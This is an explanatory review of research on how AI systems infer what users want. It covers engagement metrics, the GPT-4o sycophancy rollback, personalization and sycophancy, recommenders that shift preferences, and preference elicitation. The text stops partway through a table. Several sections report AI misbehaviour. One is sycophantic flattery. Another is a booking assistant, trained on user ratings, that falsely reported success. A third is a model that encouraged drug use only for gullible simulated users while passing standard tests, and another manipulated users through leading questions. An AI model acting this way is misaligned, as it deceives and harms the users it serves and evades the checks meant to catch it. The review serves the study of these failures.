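The second user sounds absurd, but opposite preferences can also fit one sensible action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his betting that he holds the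 tens. The two preferences are exact opposites in this hand, and each leads her to call.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They found three trivial explanations that are about as short as any can be:

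- The person wants nothing and simply follows π.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds at every step.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails at every step.

Each trivial explanation needs only a few lines of code on top of π, and any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce π. A realistic explanation has to add details of how people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to specify why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the shortest explanation would therefore favour the trivial ones. Reversing both the preference and the competence, as in the table, also leaves an explanation's length almost unchanged.

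The results on short explanations hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments.

They respond to their own result by arguing that an observer needs some assumptions about people that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. These can be modest. For example, assuming that β is positive, so that people pick what they prefer more often than not, rules out the second user in the table. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this sort.

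A statement can narrow the possibilities further. If our user says, "I like long drafts, but I was on a train," the assistant can discard what it concluded from the drafts she kept on her phone. It still has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values shift with details as trivial as question order. Asking helps because statements and behaviour tend to mislead in different circumstances. For example, being on a phone distorts which drafts she keeps, but not what she says about them.

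Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods do well on many well-defined tasks. Those methods work when their assumptions about people are roughly right, but researchers can't check those assumptions using only the behaviour the methods learn from.

### Longer sessions, less satisfied users

Online platforms often assume that people spend time on what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that relies on this assumption to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have eaten them without thinking and wish the host would put them somewhere else.

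Their model divides a user into two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. She looks at a series of items, such as videos. While she is still interested, each is worth *v* to her on average, and each costs her *W*, the value of what she could have done instead. After each item there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p*, which the researchers call moreishness, that an item appeals to system 1, so that she goes on to the next without deciding to. If she visits at all, her expected session length and net benefit are

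items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the ones she watched after she no longer wanted more. She stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows the results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Expected items viewed | Expected net benefit |
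|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Longest session before she quits | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

When a platform increases moreishness, sessions double from 5 items to 10, while the user's benefit falls from 5 to zero. If the platform increases it slightly more, she suddenly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length always leaves her with no net benefit. A ten-item session can also come from content that holds her interest for longer, as in the last row, and the platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely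 from its assumption about what their behaviour means.

Sessions can grow longer without compulsion when content takes more time to deliver less value, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Message counts could likewise be a misleading measure of satisfaction with a writing assistant, since a user who needs six attempts to get a usable email sends more messages than one who needs a single attempt.

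Session length is a good guide to benefit when none of a platform's content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check this. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, but a platform can use them to find out whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction before it relies on session length. It can also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they stay.

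This model is theoretical and has no supporting data. Its central assumption is that what the reflective self wants is what she really wants, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. Somebody might reasonably object that she did want an unplanned evening of videos. The model also treats her tastes as fixed, so it leaves out preference shift, in which using a system changes what she wants.

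### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's ranking of posts with what users said they wanted. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users through an online marketplace for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

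The chronological tweets were the baseline, so the comparison accounts for whom people had chosen to follow. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and report differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers typically varied within the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
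| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expressed anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expressed hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, the ranking chose ones that users wanted less than those they would have seen in date order. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a system that measured only time would have counted the political tweets as part of that success.

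Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from people's answers, using the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. Asking people what they wanted therefore made the feed less hostile but may have made it more one-sided, though the effect could differ with a larger pool, since Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of these tweets. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed had much less hostility towards opponents without showing more content from the reader's own side.

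The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey rather than while scrolling. The study also covers only one period, and Twitter's ranking system may have changed since. It is good evidence that what people engage with on a large platform can differ from what they say they want, but the gaps may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

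### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

Deliberate ratings can mislead too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

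OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the size of that effect is unknown.

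The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, a model trained on thumbs-up data will also do well in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the user data looked good. The testers' doubts were a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI later said that overriding them was the wrong decision.

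*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only limited support for the simple explanation of sycophancy that the episode encouraged, that people reward flattery and models learn to supply it. The researchers took three public collections of human choices between answers and used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated what the user had said. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous chatbots, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 28% of comparisons, less validating in 20% and equally validating in the rest. The gap was slightly larger in Anthropic's collection of choices by paid workers, and only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

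Agreeing with the user is often correct, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the user was wrong. When someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23 points, while the Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Choosing an answer therefore rewarded flattery in one setting but not the other, and a developer needs to know who was choosing, and under what instructions, before treating the choice as a judgement of quality. These collections don't include ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, so they can't show what happened in April 2025.

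Praise in ordinary conversation similarly varies with the setting. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, where people mostly used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise were clearer and better specified than average. In Chatbot Arena, the requests that led to praise were the poorest. Many users there were praising a model to influence its next answer, so it would be a mistake to record their praise as satisfaction with the previous one.

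### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Several studies have since tested this. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges replace their usual chatbot with the study's for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

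The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile (a summary of the student that software extracted from the history). The table gives the share of sycophantic answers with no background and the estimated change in percentage points for the other two conditions.

| Model | No background | With full history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
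| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the information about the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers excluded the 38% of conversation histories that led the model to produce gibberish. The effect isn't inevitable, since GPT 5.1 didn't show it.

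Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular person, and gave them to 14 models. They counted agreement as inappropriate only where the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Placing the person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The two studies used different models, messages and instructions, so the difference between 7 points and 45 doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

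The increase doesn't always depend on facts about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that conversations with a different invented person also raised inappropriate agreement, whereas long analytical text slightly lowered it. In Jain and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more agreeable even after unrelated synthetic conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only 5.5% of sycophantic answers were specific to particular profiles, meaning that at most a quarter of the invented users received a sycophantic answer to the same question. Most occurred regardless of the user. Some of those answers might have been sycophantic without any profile, but the pattern suggests that correcting a wrong entry in a user's profile would often not stop the sycophancy.

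A model's accurate knowledge of a user can also affect its answers. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain government policies and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference by itself. When a model had correctly inferred a student's views, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to them on a four-point scale. Correctly inferring a student's beliefs doesn't establish that she wanted explanations that matched them.

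Memory also gives a chatbot more opportunities to accept false claims about the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots that remember their users, includes such claims. If our user says, "As I told you last month, I never want greetings in my emails," the assistant may agree that she did, even if it has no record of it.

The wording of a question may also lead a model to misjudge what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe what the person behind a message was probably looking for. For messages seeking personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the replies. They then located patterns in the models' activations that corresponded to such descriptions. Adjusting those patterns changed how sycophantic the answers were, which is evidence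 that the models' assumptions help cause sycophancy. Making a model treat the user as someone who wanted objectivity had the opposite of the expected effect and did not reduce sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues trace the mistake to training on conversations between people. Someone who asks a friend "Did I mess up?" may well want comfort. When the researchers asked people what they would expect in reply to the same questions, respondents wanted objective information significantly more often from an AI than from another person.

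## Can a system change the preferences it is learning?

Suppose the user on her phone really prefers long drafts, but the writing assistant estimates that she prefers short ones and writes every email in about 90 words. After two months of sending short emails, she finds her old ones rambling, and she keeps short drafts at her desk too. The assistant's estimate has become correct, partly because the assistant acted on it.

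A system that learns a person's preferences can create a feedback loop. The system acts on its estimate of what she wants, the action changes what she experiences, her later behaviour reflects that experience, and the system treats the behaviour as confirmation. If her taste has changed, the loop has produced a preference shift, but it can also confirm the estimate while her taste stays the same. If an assistant writes only short drafts, its log will only show her keeping short drafts, whether she has come to like them or has given up asking for longer ones.

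### A feed that gains by changing its user's taste

The assistant changed its user's preferences by accident, but a system that plans ahead can have an incentive to change them. Imagine a video feed that shows our user one video per round, chosen to maximise the total minutes she watches. She watches 6 minutes of every science video. She watches 2 minutes of the first gossip video, but each gossip video strengthens her taste for gossip, so she watches the next one for 2 minutes longer, up to a limit of 10 minutes.

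| Round | Science only: minutes this round | Science only: total | Gossip only: minutes this round | Gossip only: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 10 | 80 |

A feed that looks only one round ahead always shows science, because 6 is more than 2. A feed that plans for ten rounds does best by showing only gossip. It can learn this without any concept of taste, by finding through trial and error across many users that sequences starting with gossip earn more in total.

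Whether the gossip feed served her well depends on whether we judge it by her original taste or her later one. Ten gossip videos were originally worth 20 minutes to her, and ten science videos were worth 60. After her taste changes, the ten gossip videos are worth 100 minutes.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that designers predict such shifts before releasing a recommender. The method trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates a user's preferences, and a choice model much like the Boltzmann rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it select some items, simulates the user's choice, adds that choice to the user's history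 and repeats.

The designer then needs a way to tell whether a predicted shift is a problem. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. They scored the items she chose three times, once according to each baseline and once according to her current preferences. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores.

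The test used simulated users, since nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. The simulated users drifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could do better by moving people towards those preferences. The table gives the average value of what users chose.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
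|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender earned the most engagement, with choices that users would originally have considered worthless. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, so one-step optimisation was only a partial remedy. The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term recommender, a large loss for a company that sells advertising.

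A designer would have to rely on the learned model of users, which was too optimistic. It predicted a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalised recommender trained on it, but the true score was 3.36. It still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which shifting preferences would be rewarded, so their results don't indicate how often real recommenders do it. They also acknowledge that the baselines are crude. A system designed only to satisfy initial preferences would hold back a user who was growing out of a taste.

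### The earlier self and the later self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a system should optimise when preferences change. They replace the usual fixed reward function *R* with *R*_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action *a* can change θ as well as the state of the world *s*, so the two evolve together:

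(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T(· | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

In one of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his reactions as they occur does best by converting him. No policy is best by both his original preferences and his new ones, because he would at first want the system never to show him such material and, once converted, would want it always to.

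The length of the planning horizon affects a system's incentive to influence preferences, but no length removes it altogether. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with a one-way change, that if the person's average long-run reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it, a long enough horizon always makes the influence worthwhile. With clickbait, a short horizon creates the incentive, because clickbait gets a click immediately but reduces trust later. Only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

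They then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it wins her over |
| Those she had at the start | The system holds her to views she might have outgrown |
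| Those she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter their course | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| A set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
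| All of them, so that every possible self finds the system no worse than its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to the first row, and RLHF comes closest to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Both matches are simplifications.

Giving priority to the earlier self can make someone miserable, even though it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him to write long after he wants to stop. In a more everyday case, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant must either refuse what she wants now or defeat the purpose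 of her earlier request.

These toy examples assume that the system knows exactly what the person wants and how that will change. This strengthens the argument, since the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. The numbers aren't enough to resolve the dilemma either. If the same −100 and later +100s described a reluctant pupil learning to enjoy the piano, most people would want the teacher to persist.

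### Training that singles out susceptible users

A chatbot can adapt its influence to each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the latest version of the model, another language model supplied their ratings, and training made well-rated answers more likely.

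The researchers set up the ratings so that harmful answers could earn approval, and the models learned to give them within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, a model encouraged drug use when the user hoped to hear that it was fine. When a booking assistant's tool failed, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded. In a setting closer to preference shift, where users were undecided about trying something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Those users rated the conversation well because the simulation gave them a good experience afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

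In the next experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other 98% implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, presumably because those tests contained no sign of a susceptible user.

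Countermeasures only partly worked. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though they improved the test scores. Removing conversations that a second model classified as harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give ratings like these. That is plausible, but the model also has to be able to recognise that minority. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a later study of training on mixed groups of users, notes that the targeting occurred where users' traits were visible. Theory predicts that when those traits are hidden, training fits an average of the different types of user. A chatbot with memory may have stored traits that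 would let it tell users apart.

Later work with real people partly supports this picture. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real past conflict with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. A conversation can therefore change what someone intends to do, and the added trust may lead people to give the positive ratings that produce more sycophancy. The experiment doesn't establish how long the change lasts. Neither it nor OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update shows a deployed chatbot singling out susceptible users.

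### Preferences that form during the choice

The feed's user began with a clear taste for science, but people often start without clear preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research, including the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 article "The Construction of Preference", which suggests that people often form preferences on the spot, based on how the options are presented and what they can compare them with. More people favour a medical treatment when a doctor describes its results as survival rates rather than death rates, even though the odds are identical. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

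Making a choice can change a person's preferences. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If our user has no view about length and picks the shorter of two drafts, she may develop a mild preference for short emails, and the assistant would then record a preference it helped create.

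Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how a system influences the development of preferences, instead of matching the system to a snapshot of them. They build on the 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues, but divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. Within this model, a system may improve the person's well-being only in ways that meet five constraints:

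- **Inner coherence.** It doesn't set her layers of preference against each other, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a goal.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she approves of what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system doesn't worsen factual errors that her preferences depend on.
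- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

### Who decides which changes are good?

The video feed could satisfy one of these constraints, reflective endorsement, because that constraint relies on the judgment of a later self whom the feed has already changed. After ten rounds of gossip videos, the user likes gossip, and by her new taste the feed did better than it would have by showing her science.

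Bounded influence is more likely to catch it. If without the feed she would have kept watching gossip for 2 minutes, four gossip videos move her 8 minutes away from that baseline. A limit of 4 minutes would stop the feed after two videos. But somebody has to choose the limit and the baseline, and a limit that blocks the gossip feed might also block a course that teaches her to enjoy poetry.

Kanwal and Tran leave open which changes count as improvements. They accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor.

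Each possible decision-maker has a weakness. A company can measure the shifts, but it may profit from the ones that keep people watching. The user has the best claim to decide, and she could say in advance how she is willing to change, but Alice's instruction about food shows that a person's earlier instructions can bind her after she stops agreeing with them. Outside experts are most reliable when judging factual errors, which is why the fourth constraint excludes moral disagreements. The proposal is useful in practice because it forces designers to state their limits and baselines, so that other people can challenge them.

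### Questions and defaults also shape answers

A system may still change users' preferences when it asks what they want or gives them controls. Kanwal and Tran regard asking as an intervention in itself, and their model treats the way a system presents information, frames options and requests input as a separate source of influence, which designers set.

The writing assistant could ask our user, "Shall I keep this concise, or include all the detail?" Some undecided users will choose "concise" because it sounds like a virtue, while "all the detail" sounds like a burden. A length setting that starts at 120 words makes 120 seem normal, and a slider that stops at 200 prevents her from choosing the longer emails she might have liked. If she keeps the default for a year, she may come to find anything longer excessive. Her taste would then have changed much as it did when the assistant guessed what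 she wanted, even though she never changed the setting.

A system can also manipulate users by asking questions. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the booking assistant steered users away from a trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Someone reading the transcript could mistake that for a considerate clarifying question.

Questions and settings are still easier to examine than a hidden estimate of what users want. A designer can reverse the order of two options, reword them or change the default for half of the users, then check whether the answers change. If they do, the answers partly reflect the design. To detect a preference shift caused by a feed, the designer would need something like the 2022 method by Carroll and colleagues.

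### Judging an answer two days later

Most feedback on chatbots comes within moments of the answer, before the user has acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these early judgements with later ones. Eight regular chatbot users installed a browser extension for two weeks. When a conversation concerned one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompted the user for a rating. If the user later opened an email that appeared to be related, the extension displayed the old answer and prompted them for another rating.

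The extension captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these pairs and fell in 32 of those. Relevance changed more often, in 54, but a third of those changes were upward. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and that is weak evidence because, if the five qualities in the published comparison were independent, chance would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The captured conversations were also mostly about homework (69%).

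The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, and a colleague told her that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine, found parts of it confusing and turned to YouTube for help. Both had learned more about the answers, and their standards may not have changed. This gives a designer a reason to favour their later judgement that doesn't apply to Bob, whose later judgement came from the influence in question.

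The two causes can be hard to separate. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that hindsight may affect a second rating and that their prompts may have made people more critical. Similarly, the participant with the recipe said that repeatedly answering the same questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and that she had begun to discount its praise.

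## How can a system ask users what they want?

If a user keeps three short drafts, a writing assistant can't tell from that alone whether she likes short emails or was reading on her phone. It could ask her about this, and about tone, greetings and jargon, but she will lose patience before it has asked everything, so it needs a way to choose its questions. A standard method is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the one whose answer should remove the most uncertainty on average.

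Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If the assistant gives probability *p* to "she prefers short drafts", its entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This entropy is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the assistant is certain. For each question it could ask, the assistant works out how likely each answer is, what it would believe after hearing that answer, and how much entropy would remain. It averages the remaining entropy over the possible answers and subtracts the result from its current entropy.

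Suppose the assistant starts with a 0.5 probability that she prefers short emails, and expects her to answer "Do you prefer short emails?" correctly 90% of the time. Her answer will move that probability to 0.9 or 0.1, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields about 0.53 bits. Watching her choose a draft yields only about 0.16 bits, because with β = 1 she chooses the length she prefers 73% of the time, which moves the probability to 0.73 or 0.27. The assistant would have to watch about five choices to learn as much as it would from one answer.

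| Evidence | Belief beforehand | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered correctly 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| One observed choice, matching her preference 73% of the time | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| The same direct question, after three short drafts | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The last row shows how a bad choice model can stop a system from asking. If she was on her phone, the three drafts gave the assistant no information, and the question is still worth 0.53 bits. But the assistant is already 95% sure, so it values the question at 0.12 bits and may ask about jargon instead.

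Information gain screens out questions whose answers are predictable, such as "Do you want your emails to be clear?", and questions she would answer at random because she doesn't understand them. It doesn't measure how much a preference matters, so a bit of information about her sign-off counts as much as a bit about email length. It also only ranks questions and doesn't show whether the best one is worth interrupting her to ask.

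### Asking with pairs of answers

People often find it easier to choose between two drafts than to describe their taste. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces AMPLe, a method for choosing which two drafts to show a user. It assumes that existing models can score an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Users differ in how much weight they give each attribute, and AMPLe tries to find those weights.

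Suppose a user gives brevity weight *w* and detail weight 1 − *w*. Draft A scores 0.8 for brevity and 0.3 for detail, while draft B scores 0.4 and 0.7. She should prefer A if *w* is above 0.5 and B if it is below. If the system initially considers every value of *w* equally likely, this is an ideal pair to show her, because she is equally likely to pick either draft and her choice makes half of the possible values less likely. If she picks A and the system allows a 20% chance that she chose wrongly, it now assigns an 80% probability to *w* being above 0.5. The next pair should therefore divide the range at about 0.69, since *w* is now equally likely to be above or below that value.

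Oh and colleagues describe this as a kind of binary search. Because AMPLe models every answer as equally likely to be wrong, the rule also picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

AMPLe replaces the Boltzmann rule with a fixed chance of error to avoid a problem with the usual way of updating beliefs. Oh and colleagues prove that a system that picks comparisons at random and updates its belief in the usual way may never arrive at the user's true weights, however many answers it collects. Its estimate can drift towards an extreme user who cares about a single attribute. AMPLe removes this drift by treating each answer only as a sign of which side of the line the user's weights are on. Because it allows for error, one mistaken answer can't permanently rule out her true weights.

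In tests with simulated users, AMPLe's personalised answers won 76% of the time against those of a version that used the same update but picked its comparisons at random. They won 84% of the time against those of a version that chose its comparisons carefully but updated in the usual way. How the system learned from users' choices therefore mattered at least as much as which comparisons it showed them. With four attributes and a simulated user who sometimes erred, AMPLe took up to 40 comparisons to settle, which is a lot to ask of a person. Like UPSHIFT, it does not allow for preferences that depend on the task.

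In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, USERALIGN, on real people. The system generates 20 answers to a question about food, or 40 images, and asks the user to choose between two at a time. After each choice, it discards every hypothesis about her taste that contradicts it. It then shows her the current favourite beside the candidate that could still beat it by the most. Unlike AMPLe, USERALIGN treats every choice as correct, which the researchers defend for short sessions in which people know what they want.

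The study had 960 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some played a character and others followed their own taste. At the end, each participant compared the system's selection with the answer the model would have given anyone. The table shows how often those following their own taste preferred the system's selection.

| Task | Comparisons made | Selection at random, no questions | Selection after random comparisons | Selection by USERALIGN |
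|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so no single gap between the last two columns is conclusive, though USERALIGN also came out ahead in all four tests with role-played characters. Asking users to compare options at all had a bigger effect than choosing the comparisons well. Five random comparisons raised the food selection result from 44% to 73%, and choosing them carefully added about 6 points.

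### A language model as interviewer

Comparisons can only reveal users' preferences about differences between the options shown, while a language model can ask about anything. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In its example, a user says she likes articles about science, especially AI and outer space, but not finance. When asked about her hobbies, she adds that she plays tennis and reads a lot about it, which she hadn't thought to mention.

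Li and colleagues had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 interview people by inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended ones. The researchers had first tried free conversation, but the model repeated itself or followed up on the latest remark and lost track of the task. They told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, but it didn't calculate information gain.

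| Task | What people judged afterwards | Alternatives to the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending content | 16 articles they might want to read | Writing a prompt; labelling random articles; labelling articles chosen for variety |
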